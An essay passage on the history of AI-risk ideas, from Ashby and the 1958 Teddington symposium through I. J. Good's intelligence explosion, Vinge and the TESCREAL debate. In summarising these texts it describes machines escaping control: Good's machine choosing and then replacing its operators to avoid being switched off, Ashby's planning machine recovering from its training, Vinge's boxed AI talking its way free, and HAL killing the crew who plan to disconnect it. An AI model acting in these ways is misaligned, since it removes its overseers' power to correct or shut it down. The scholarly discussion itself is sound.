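Ashby, who had by then moved to the University of Illinois, stated the limits of selection more clearly in the same year as Minsky's article. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, a paper for a computer conference in Los Angeles, Ashby (1961) argued that both people and computers show their intelligence by appropriate selection. Neither can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

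Suppose a burglar has a million keys, one of which opens the door. If he knows nothing about the lock, his chance of picking the right key is one in a million. If he learns 10 bits of information about it, he can narrow the choice to about a thousand keys, but however talented he is, he can't narrow it further without more.

This limit still allows machines to exceed people. Ashby wrote that we can make machines "as intelligent as we please", so long as their intelligence does not exceed their power to receive and process information. A machine can select better than a person if it takes in more information or does more with what it takes in, as AlphaGo Zero did with the rules of Go.

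Physics also limits how much information a machine can process. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann calculated that a gram of matter can process at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could have processed about 10⁹² bits since the Earth formed. A thousand parts with two settings each have about 10³⁰¹ combinations. No machine could try them all, so a machine that solves a problem of this size must have found some structure in it. Asaro lists a 1968 paper in which Ashby discussed the consequences of Bremermann's limit for information-processing systems.

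### Recognising a good answer

Ashby's paper on the intelligence amplifier has recently attracted new readers. Dan Davies, an economist who writes about how organisations make decisions, credits Richard O'Rourke with bringing it out of the archives. In *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, a newsletter post, Davies sets out what he learned from O'Rourke, whom he met at the annual conference of the Cybernetics Society. On this reading, the key feature of intelligence is the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. If the judging is good enough, almost any source of variety can supply the answers. People can then build a machine that solves problems they could not solve themselves, provided they can recognise a solution.

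This is a fair account of the veto, but even a perfect judge is of little use if an acceptable answer takes 400,000 years to appear. Davies acknowledges that the machine must also explore the possibilities efficiently. Modern language models differ most from Ashby's design here, because their answers are far from random. Suppose a model produces the right equation once in a hundred attempts. Picking one answer out of a hundred takes under 7 bits, so the model has done about 66 of the 73 bits of selection before anyone judges its answers. Ashby's rule of 1961 still holds, because the model got the necessary information from its training.

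The idea that everything depends on the judge made Davies sceptical about the future of AI. He called the human brain a very powerful detector of wrongness and thought it a significantly better algorithm than anything that runs on silicon. He guessed that people would soon realise AI needed another advance, at least as fundamental as the invention of neural networks, before it could do some of the things its promoters claimed. He thought that even in writing computer code, the industry had nearly exhausted what it could achieve with more computing power. He also bet that the problems of managing large organisations would remain as intractable as before.

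The general forecast did badly in 2026. *The Sampo*, an essay on working with AI, describes how the computer scientist Donald Knuth, Filip Stappers and the model Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. By the end of the year, AI systems, which were still neural networks, had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and were often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

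Davies had allowed for some of this. In a follow-up post, *because i say so thats why*, he argues that there is always a "human in the loop", because somebody has to decide whether the work has succeeded. He makes a possible exception for mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, although a person may still have to confirm that the machine proved the right theorem. He considers theorem proving unusual and warns against assuming other fields will follow. Programming is a harder case for his argument. Computers can run tests that reject many faulty programs but usually cannot establish that a program does everything its users want, yet AI systems still improved at programming.

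His reading of Ashby may explain part of this success, since proofs and programs are much easier to check than a company's strategy. A reorganisation may take years to produce results, and the people involved may disagree about whether those results are good. AI's record in mathematics and programming is therefore weak evidence about Davies's bet on management, which could still prove right.

The weakest part of Ashby's argument is the assumption that people will remain the best judges. He regarded the selector as a mechanism like any other, and his theory does not require the selector to be a human brain. AlphaGo Zero's neural network learned to judge Go positions better than almost any person can. People can decide what they want a machine to achieve and still be worse than the machine at judging which actions will achieve it.

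Davies suggests that we drop the term "artificial intelligence" and return to "intelligence amplification", because the purpose of these systems is to give a human decision-maker the answers they are most likely to accept. A commenter on the post pointed out that software developers use "human in the loop" more strictly, to mean a person who must approve any harmful or irreversible action before the system takes it. If a company puts an AI-written program straight into use and it publishes customers' credit card numbers, someone will certainly decide that the work has failed, but only after the numbers are public.

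## 1958 to 1965: the Teddington symposium and Good's ultraintelligent machine

Two years after Ashby published his design for an intelligence amplifier, enough people were trying to build intelligent machines to fill a four-day conference. Albert Uttley organised the conference, "Mechanisation of Thought Processes", at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London, from 24 to 27 November 1958. According to *Machines with Experience*, a report in the American magazine Time, its purpose was to lift computers "above the rank of half-witted prodigies".

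Four Ratio Club members, Ashby, Barlow, MacKay and Uttley, contributed papers to *Mechanisation of Thought Processes* (1959), the National Physical Laboratory's two-volume proceedings of the symposium. The American speakers included Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Warren McCulloch, the programming pioneer Grace Hopper and the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Ashby's paper was about habituation, an animal's tendency to react less and less to a repeated stimulus. He missed the club's last reunion, which took place on the symposium's final day.

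### Programs and networks

Three weeks later, Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) described two ways of designing an intelligent machine. One is to analyse an activity that takes intelligence, such as chess, and write a program that does it. The other is to copy the structure of the brain, which might work even if nobody understands why. The speakers at Teddington disagreed about which was more promising.

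In "Programs with Common Sense", McCarthy proposed an "advice taker" that would store statements in formal logic and deduce what to do from them. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. From statements about where he and his car are, and what distances he can walk or drive, the program would deduce that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport. Users could improve the program by giving it new facts, without rewriting it. Turing had sketched a similar machine in 1950, which would carry out its teacher's commands by drawing conclusions from what the teacher told it.

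The Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which Good had recently proposed founding. He also objected that the hard part of such reasoning is finding the relevant premises. Someone planning a trip to the airport ignores thousands of facts but may need one that nobody has mentioned, such as that the car is out of petrol.

Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron, a network loosely based on the brain. A grid of light-sensitive points sends signals through random connections to a layer of units, each of which favours one of two responses. When the machine gives the response the experimenter wants, he strengthens the units that contributed to it. Nobody has to define a square for the machine or understand how it tells squares from circles. Like the homeostat, it could exceed its designer by ending up with settings he had not foreseen.

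Good supported the idea but was unimpressed by the results. He had heard a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles, and thought this possible because each new square would largely overlap one the machine had already been shown. He had also heard, second-hand, that Rosenblatt told the symposium that his new mathematical work replaced his earlier work and was itself incorrect. Good's list of Rosenblatt's contributions began with his choice of "a good name".

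Other speakers also discussed learning. Uttley described how a nervous system might calculate the probability of one event given another. He had already built a small machine with nine photocells and trained it to recognise T-shaped shadows. Oliver Selfridge, an American computer scientist, presented "Pandemonium", a design in which many simple detectors work at the same time. The detector that finds the best match signals most strongly. The British programmer Christopher Strachey commented on a paper about learning machines, both at the meeting and in the press, according to *Symposium on the Mechanization of Thought Processes*, an entry in the Bodleian Libraries' catalogue of his papers.

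### Barlow on redundancy and intelligence

In his paper on the brain, Horace Barlow suggested that the senses recode their messages to remove redundancy, the part of a message that the receiver could have predicted. The human eye has more than a hundred million light receptors but only about a million nerve fibres leading to the brain, so it cannot send every receptor's signal separately.

Suppose two neighbouring receptors, A and B, each send a pulse when they detect light. Neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike, so the receptors agree 90 per cent of the time. A simple recoding keeps A's signal but replaces B's with a pulse sent only when A and B disagree.

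| A | B | How often | Pulses before recoding | Pulses after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Light | Light | 45% | 2 | 1 |
| Light | Dark | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Dark | Light | 5% | 1 | 1 |

The average falls from 1 pulse to 0.6, and no information is lost, because the brain can work out B's signal from the other two. The pair carries 1.47 bits either way, although two fibres could carry 2. The new signal is also useful because it marks an edge. Real nerve cells in the eye behave somewhat like this, responding strongly to edges and changes and weakly to even, steady light.

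The recoding saves pulses only because neighbouring points usually match. In a world of tiny chequerboards it would use more pulses than the original. To form a good code, a nervous system therefore has to discover what is regular in its surroundings, and Barlow likened this task to an intelligence test. Someone who sees 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and realises that each number is double the last can replace the list with its first number and a rule. A scientist who finds a law does the same for a large set of observations.

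Finding regularities is only part of intelligence, because an animal must also know which of them matter to it. Barlow later wrote, in "Redundancy Reduction Revisited" (2001), that he had overemphasised compression, and that the brain needs to recognise redundancy more than to remove it. But his original idea started a large and productive field of research on the senses. Much of the club's best work, including Merton's on muscle control and Rushton's on colour vision, also used ideas from engineering to explain living things and made no forecast about machines.

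### Good's lecture at IBM

Good made a forecast in a lecture on perceptrons, which he gave on 17 December 1958 at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM printed the lecture the following June. Near the end, he said that once people had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

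This is the earliest of Good's texts in which the argument is easy to find, but it may not be the first to contain it. In 1965 he cited three earlier statements of the argument: the IBM lecture, a 1962 essay, and his 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree, the Cambridge computer scientist who agreed with Ada Lovelace about the limits of machines. Good therefore seems to have had at least part of the idea while working for British intelligence and attending the Ratio Club.

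Good probably owed some of this argument to Turing, his wartime colleague at Bletchley Park. In his 1950 paper in Mind, Turing compared minds to atomic piles. When a neutron enters a pile below the critical size, the disturbance dies away, but in a larger pile it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most minds were "sub-critical", because an idea put to them produces less than one idea in reply on average, while in a few minds one idea can lead to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical". Good applied the same reasoning to machines that produce machines, and also wrote of a critical size.

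The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to this idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline by the AI safety writer Luke Muehlhauser, quotes his claim that above a critical size, machines that build machines could produce ever more complex ones, in a process that could become "explosive". Von Neumann was talking about complexity in general, while Good meant a machine more intelligent than its designers.

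Good argued that if a mechanical brain is of little use until it nearly reaches the critical size for improving itself, people will go from having no very good machines to having many superb ones in a short time. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would produce useful results earlier and "give human beings a chance to adapt". It would help only if people used the extra time. The work might also bring the critical machine forward by just as much, which would cancel the gain, but Good did not consider this.

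Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1988. His guess applied only if someone built one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

### Where Good worked and who published him

Good next made his argument in "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", a seven-page essay in *The Scientist Speculates*. He edited this anthology of "partly baked ideas" with Alan Mayne and the biologist John Maynard Smith. He then developed the argument in two talks in the United States, which he turned into *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

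| Date | Lecture or text | Good's employer | Host or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958, printed June 1959 | "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata" | Royal Naval Scientific Service | IBM, Yorktown Heights |
| 1962 | "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence" | Admiralty Research Laboratory, Teddington | Heinemann, London, then Basic Books, New York |
| October 1962 | Talk on biocommunications | Institute for Defense Analyses, Princeton | Neuropsychiatric Institute, University of California, Los Angeles |
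| January 1963 | Talk on artificial intelligence | Institute for Defense Analyses | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |
| Drafted April 1963, published 1965 | "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time of publication | Academic Press, New York |

Until 1964, Good worked for the British navy and an American defence research institute while he developed the argument. He presented it to computer engineers and brain scientists, mostly in the United States, and gave one of the talks behind the 1965 paper in California. The paper appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a series for specialists, so probably far fewer people came across it at the time than had heard Turing on the radio.

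### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones. The result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and people would soon be no match for the machines. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

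Good left out a step that his argument needs. By definition, the machine designs better than any person, but to start an explosion it has to design something better than itself. This follows if the first machine was the best that people could build, since a better designer should be able to improve on it. But a large team would have built that machine over many years, with specialised factories, and a machine that surpasses each member of the team is not necessarily better than the whole team. Good could have replied that its owners would build more copies and let them work together, though this might have been slow at the price he expected for the first machine.

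Good did consider two other objections. In August 1962 the computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He gave no evidence for that figure. He also mentioned that whales have about three times as many nerve cells as people, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If none are, doubling the size of a brain may do less than he supposed.

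The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead add new equipment to itself and gradually improve out of all recognition. However, a machine that cared about its present aims might be wary of this too, since the changes may alter those aims.

### Whether each improvement is harder than the last

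Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may get smaller. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successor scores 110. The table shows what happens if every later gain is half as large as the one before, the same size, or 1.2 times as large.

| Size of each gain | After 10 redesigns | After 20 redesigns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
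| Half the previous gain | 120 | 120 | Never passes 120 |
| Same as the previous gain | 200 | 300 | Rises steadily |
| 1.2 times the previous gain | 360 | 1,967 | Rises faster and faster |

In the first row, each machine is better than the one that designed it, as Good predicted, but there is no explosion. Good had used this kind of mathematics in 1950 to work out how many forceful moves a chess machine would have to examine, and there too the answer depended on whether the multiplier was above or below 1.

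The time each redesign takes also matters. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the machines can finish any number of redesigns within two years, and even equal gains would add up without limit in that time. A faster machine can shorten the thinking but may not be able to shorten the building and testing by as much.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that the gains will probably shrink. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he points out that people have often had tools that help improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. People make the easy improvements first, and the rest take more work.

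Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, agrees that Good's conclusion needs more support and treats the question as one about the returns from reinvesting intelligence. He answers the objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by arguing that throughout the history of technology the problems got harder while the human brain stayed much the same, whereas in an intelligence explosion the researchers would improve too. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence from that of our ape-like ancestors without any sign that each step was far harder than the last.

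This is a good reason not to rely on the history of technology, but it does not show that the multiplier would be above 1. Good thought the most remarkable thing a person learns is what a baby learns when it becomes familiar with objects and sounds, so "most of the struggle" would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. If he was right, progress should get easier around the human level. But he offered this as an opinion, and even if the steps from ape to human are easy, those beyond the best human scientists could be hard. His argument therefore does not justify the word "unquestionably". An explosion is possible, but whether it happens depends on how much each generation of machines can improve on the last, which does not follow from the definition of ultraintelligence.

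### A docile machine

Good began the 1965 paper by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Gizmodo notes that people who quote the paper usually leave out this sentence and the condition that the machine be docile. Together, the sentence and the condition show that Good saw the machine as humanity's best hope but thought people might fail to control it.

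The condition is hard to rely on, because people would have to decide whether to believe the machine's advice on how to control it. A machine that resisted control could give bad advice. The advice would be safest from a machine that already accepted control, but people would need it least then. Still, people can often check a method they could not have thought of themselves, and an honest machine might point out a fault in its own design or warn them about its successors.

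In 1958 Good said that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". He did not say how to do this, or how to make sure that each machine passed the aim on to the next. Ashby's 1948 story illustrates the difficulty of giving a machine such an aim, since the builders of his planning machine train it to act for their benefit and it recovers from the training. In an intelligence explosion, the aim would also have to survive repeated redesign. If each redesign has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the aim, it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred redesigns.

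Good said more about control in a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser's timeline quotes. Some people had suggested being ready to cut the power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. This is close to Ashby's story, in which people agree to lock the power switches on, but Good added that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He also called for an association to study the subject, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

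### What it would cost and what it would be worth

Because the machine would be expensive, Good tried to estimate its value. He started from another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, so he suggested a value of one "megakeynes", or a million times that amount (£10¹⁷).

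Good thought $100 billion might pay for simulating every nerve cell in a person, at $10 a cell. But he doubted anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million (about $280 million at the time). On his figures, spending that much would be worthwhile even with a one in a billion chance of success.

Good himself wrote that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. This weakens the calculation, since a small chance of gaining a megakeynes does not justify the spending if there is an equal chance of losing one. The calculation does show that the stakes are enormous, which is a reason to find out whether the machine's value would be positive before building it.

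In his conclusions, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but this forecast was wrong. He was closer on the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with millions of parts working at once, that learned from rewards and punishments and was good at ordinary language. This describes the leading AI systems of the 2020s fairly well, though they do not use the tiny radio transmitters he proposed for connecting the artificial nerve cells.

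### The theory of the brain

The intelligence explosion takes up only part of a four-page section in the 58-page paper. Most of the rest is about how the brain stores and recalls meaning, which Good thought the designers of the first ultraintelligent machine would need to know. He started from the work of Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who had proposed in 1949 that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of nerve cells that keep one another active. Connections that help a cell to fire grow stronger, so the group becomes easier to activate again.

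In Good's version, an assembly dominates the cortex, the brain's outer layer, for about half a second and may represent a word. As it breaks up, it leaves behind smaller groups, or subassemblies, most of which stay active for about ten seconds. They help determine which assembly comes next, so a thought depends on several earlier ones, not just the last.

Good illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of π. If the brain has one assembly for each digit, the current digit alone cannot determine the next, because 6 is followed by 5 in one place and by a different digit elsewhere. But the previous six digits may be enough, as when 415926 is followed by 5. Subassemblies that die away at different speeds would record which digits came recently and in what order, and so could set off the assembly for the next digit.

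Good also tried to work out how much of the cortex one assembly occupies, using a method librarians used to code documents on punched cards. Each subject heading has its own random set of holes, and a document's card has the holes for all its headings. The cards can distinguish the most documents when about half the holes are punched. If each heading uses a fraction *f* of the holes and a document has 20 headings, then (1 − *f*)²⁰ should equal one half, which makes *f* about 1/30. By analogy, each assembly would use about a thirtieth of the cortex. Good chose 20 because Twenty Questions is a reasonably fair game, and admitted that the result was not much better than a guess.

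A large network of this kind needs a way to stop one assembly from spreading through the whole network. Good proposed that a region deep in the brain provides negative feedback, stimulating the cortex when it is quiet and inhibiting it when it is too active.

Good's account of meaning has something in common with Barlow's theory. Suppose there are a hundred ways to state each fact. A brain that stored every wording would need 10,000 links to connect two facts, but one that stored their meanings would need only one link. Good concluded that meaning exists for economy, and that an intelligent machine would need it for the same reason. His references include six other members of the club: Ashby, MacKay, Sholl, Uttley, Walter and Woodward. He cited most of them on the brain, using Sholl's figures for the number of branches on a nerve cell, for example, and Walter's work on brain rhythms in sleep.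 His references do not include Barlow or Turing, although his plan to teach the machine like a child is very close to Turing's.

The intelligence explosion does not depend on Good's theory of the brain. Good made this point when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles he could not guess. If his theory is wrong, people might take longer to build the first machine, but it could still improve itself once it existed.

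### Good and Ashby

Good cited Ashby for the idea that almost any machine might behave intelligently if it had enough parts and connections, and he partly agreed. He wrote that a well-designed machine with a billion components might learn to be ultraintelligent, and that a carelessly designed one might too if it had ten thousand times as many. But he insisted that some design was necessary, because activity would fill the whole network if nothing inhibited it.

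Ashby and Good differed more over what a machine might do once it was cleverer than its designer. Ashby's intelligence amplifier selects better answers than its designer could, but his argument doesn't require it to design machines. AlphaGo Zero, for example, judges Go positions better than the people who wrote it, but it cannot write a Go program. Good argued for an intelligence explosion by defining his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, including machine design. A reader can therefore accept Ashby's argument and still reject Good's, either because people may not build so general a machine or because its successors may not keep improving.

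In his 1958 lecture, Good said that an organisation with an aim learns when it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. He called the method for changing that procedure a "type II" procedure, and said the organisation might learn to improve that as well, and so on upwards. The homeostat changed its settings whenever a magnet swung too far, but always by the same rule. Samuel's draughts program adjusted its weights by a method that Samuel had fixed. Neither could improve its type II procedure, which a machine would have to do to redesign itself.

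Ashby's limit on selection still applies to such a machine. It cannot choose designs better than chance would without information about which ones are better, and it may have to build and test them to find out. A chess program's result is known when the game ends, but testing whether a new machine is a better designer means waiting to see what it designs.

A machine does not have to redesign itself to escape control, however. Ashby's planning machine of 1948 took over without ever building a successor.

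## 1965 to 2026: who read these texts, and the dispute over the roots of AI risk

By 1965 Ashby, Turing and Good had all suggested in print that machines might escape people's control. How much their writing matters to today's worry about AI depends partly on who read it. A resemblance between two texts is poor evidence that the later writer read the earlier one, because two people can have the same idea independently. Citations are better evidence, although writers often look for predecessors after making up their own minds.

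### Who cited whom

The clearest example of a later writer who drew on Good is Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this change the Singularity. He quoted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, including the condition that the machine be docile.

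Vinge thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also thought locking it up would fail. A machine that thought a million times faster than its owners would have over 2,700 years of thinking time for each of their days, and could use that time to devise "helpful advice" that would set it free.

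His criticism is fair to the passage he quoted, but it overlooks that Good had in 1958 mentioned the extermination of the human race. Good later became more pessimistic. In autobiographical notes of 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction".

Vinge knew some of Good's ideas only by hearsay. He remembered hearing in the 1960s about a "Meta-Golden Rule", under which people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He attributed it to Good but could not find where Good had published it, and he asked his readers for help.

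Vinge's thirty references include neither Turing nor Ashby. He did use the phrase "Intelligence Amplification", but he meant networks and interfaces that make their users more capable, not a machine like Ashby's. He gave no source for the phrase. It may have reached him from Ashby, without Ashby's warning, through Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California who later invented the computer mouse. Engelbart cited Ashby's paper in a 1962 report on using computers to augment human intellect, but the link to Vinge is a guess.

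Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that a book of Vinge's stories convinced him of the Singularity when he was a teenager, and his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion starts from Good's argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Good's definition in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) and Turing on the child machine in the next. Stuart Russell, an English computer scientist at Berkeley, draws on Good in *Human Compatible* (2019). He also quotes two warnings Turing gave almost seventy years earlier, in a lecture on machines taking control and a radio talk about turning off the power.

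The standard textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, names Ashby and, in its latest edition, the Ratio Club. It presents Ashby as a pioneer of machines that adapt through feedback, but does not mention that he had imagined a machine taking over the valve factories.

These men also had some influence that citations don't measure. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spacecraft's computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, and far more people saw the film than read *Advances in Computers*.

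### Histories of AI risk

Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, posted a timeline of early ideas to show that arguments about AI risk had developed gradually as they passed from person to person. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article by pedrochaves, summarises his work. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) is a more formal history. The table compares these accounts of the early period with Vinge's references.

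| Source | Turing | Good | Ashby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Absent | The 1965 paper and the Meta-Golden Rule | Absent |
| Muehlhauser | The 1951 lecture | Five texts, from 1959 to 1982 | Absent |
| pedrochaves | The prediction about conversation | Texts of 1965, 1970 and 1982 | Absent |
| Burden and colleagues | The 1950 paper | The 1965 paper | Absent |

Good has three of the thirteen dated entries in Muehlhauser's timeline, more than anyone else, and Ashby has none. Muehlhauser left out works that only argued that AI was possible or predicted when it would arrive, but this rule does not explain Ashby's absence. For 1977, Muehlhauser credits Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* with the idea that a machine will try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its original purpose, and will hide its growing power until it can act. Ashby's planning machine had already done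 much the same, so by Muehlhauser's criteria Ashby should have an entry for 1948.

The early history lost detail as people summarised it. The wiki article mentions Turing's prediction about conversation but not his lecture on machines taking control. It dates the first explicit statement of the risk to 1970, although the timeline it summarises quotes Turing's 1951 lecture and Good's remark about extermination. Burden and colleagues say Good first proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965, but he had described it at IBM seven years earlier.

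Burden and colleagues describe most of the thinking before 2000 as "extremely speculative". They say more rigorous work began when Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others started to treat AI systems as agents that maximise expected value. "Extremely speculative" is fair for Turing's lecture and Good's forecast, but not for Ashby's law of requisite variety, which is a theorem.

Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, is also missing from Muehlhauser's timeline and from the early part of Burden and colleagues' history. Cybernetics as a whole seems to have dropped out of the story. The Royal Signals Institution's *Turing, Cybernetics and the Forgotten Histories of AI* describes a lecture in which the historian Colin Williams offered a possible reason. He said that in 1956 John McCarthy and others broke with cybernetics and founded artificial intelligence on logic and rules,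 and that cybernetics then lost ground in the West.

The break was only partial, because McCarthy helped edit the volume that included Ashby's paper on an intelligence amplifier. Ashby's 1948 article probably also lost readers because it appeared in a trade magazine. Few people now read old trade magazines, and anyone who looks up the article's title is likely to find his book instead. Good put his argument into one paragraph that later writers could quote in full.

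### Gebru and Torres's argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement they now criticise, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday in 2024. They wanted to explain why companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Their acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies, which Torres had described one by one in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023).

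| Ideology | Main idea | Associated people |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should turn people into a superior kind of being | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, committed to endless progress | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving machines will bring an abrupt break in history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines and spread through space | Ben Goertzel |
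| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, which matters greatly for the future | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future should be a leading moral priority | Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead |

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", as *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, puts it. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they distinguish two waves of eugenics. Supporters of the first wave tried to improve the population over generations by controlling who had children. Supporters of the second hope to improve people much faster with biotechnology and other new techniques, and Gebru and Torres place transhumanism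 in this wave.

Gebru and Torres cite the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They also cite Bostrom, who once listed among the threats to humanity's future the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. He also wrote a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list, for which he apologised in 2023. Gebru and Torres argue that such attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI, and that companies use talk of "safety" to avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people.

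The TESCREAL argument is a claim about what caused the race to build AGI. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a reply to critics, Torres calls the acronym "a term of intellectual history" and challenges doubters to explain the race without mentioning all seven ideologies. Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. In a 2025 Tribune interview, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres said that singularitarianism became a cohesive doctrine in the 1990s and early 2000s. All of this could be true even if people had worried about superintelligent machines earlier.

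Other writers have applied the argument more directly to AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism, cites Gebru and Torres for the view that the AI safety movement's intellectual roots lie in the second wave of eugenics. It also argues that the movement's preoccupation with catastrophe has shaped the safety policies of leading AI companies. In *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) reviews a book on the legacies of eugenics in AI and recommends it as a cure for both hype and doom.

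Huxley championed both eugenics and transhumanism, so the link between them is well supported. Eugenics has a much weaker link to worry about superintelligent machines. The intelligence explosion, which is central to singularitarianism, came from Good through Vinge rather than from eugenics.

### The claim of a Californian origin

In 1995 Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught in London, coined the phrase "the Californian ideology" for a mixture of hippie counterculture, free-market economics and faith in technology. Torres suggests that a deeper history would trace parts of TESCREAL to this ideology, but acknowledges having published nothing on the connection and recommends it to students as a doctoral topic. The claim that worry over superintelligence has Californian origins is therefore still a proposal.

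A good deal of evidence supports this view for the period after 1980. Vinge taught in San Diego, and a revised version of his paper appeared in Whole Earth Review, a Californian magazine. Max More organised the Extropians from Los Angeles. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes transhumanism as mainly an American project whose influence grew with Silicon Valley. Torres goes further and writes, without citing a survey, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A reader of the article, who also cited no survey, guessed that the true figure was under 20 per cent even among employees of technology companies.

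But many people in the later movement were not Californians. Max More grew up in England and studied at Oxford, and Bostrom, a Swede, ran his Future of Humanity Institute there. DeepMind began in London. California seems to have provided much of the movement's audience and money, but a smaller share of its ideas.

### Replies to Gebru and Torres

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that people who disagree about AI in Silicon Valley often share assumptions that outsiders would find strange. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to transform the world and intelligence to spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the beliefs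 holds the others, since an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism.

Torres denies having claimed that everyone in the bundle agrees, and calls the disputes within it a "narcissism of small differences". In Torres's view, Yudkowsky objects only to building superintelligence before anyone knows how to give it human values, and would welcome it afterwards. This is a reasonable answer about the leaders Torres quotes, but it does not address Brennan's point about people who have no interest in a posthuman future and simply do not want a machine to kill them.

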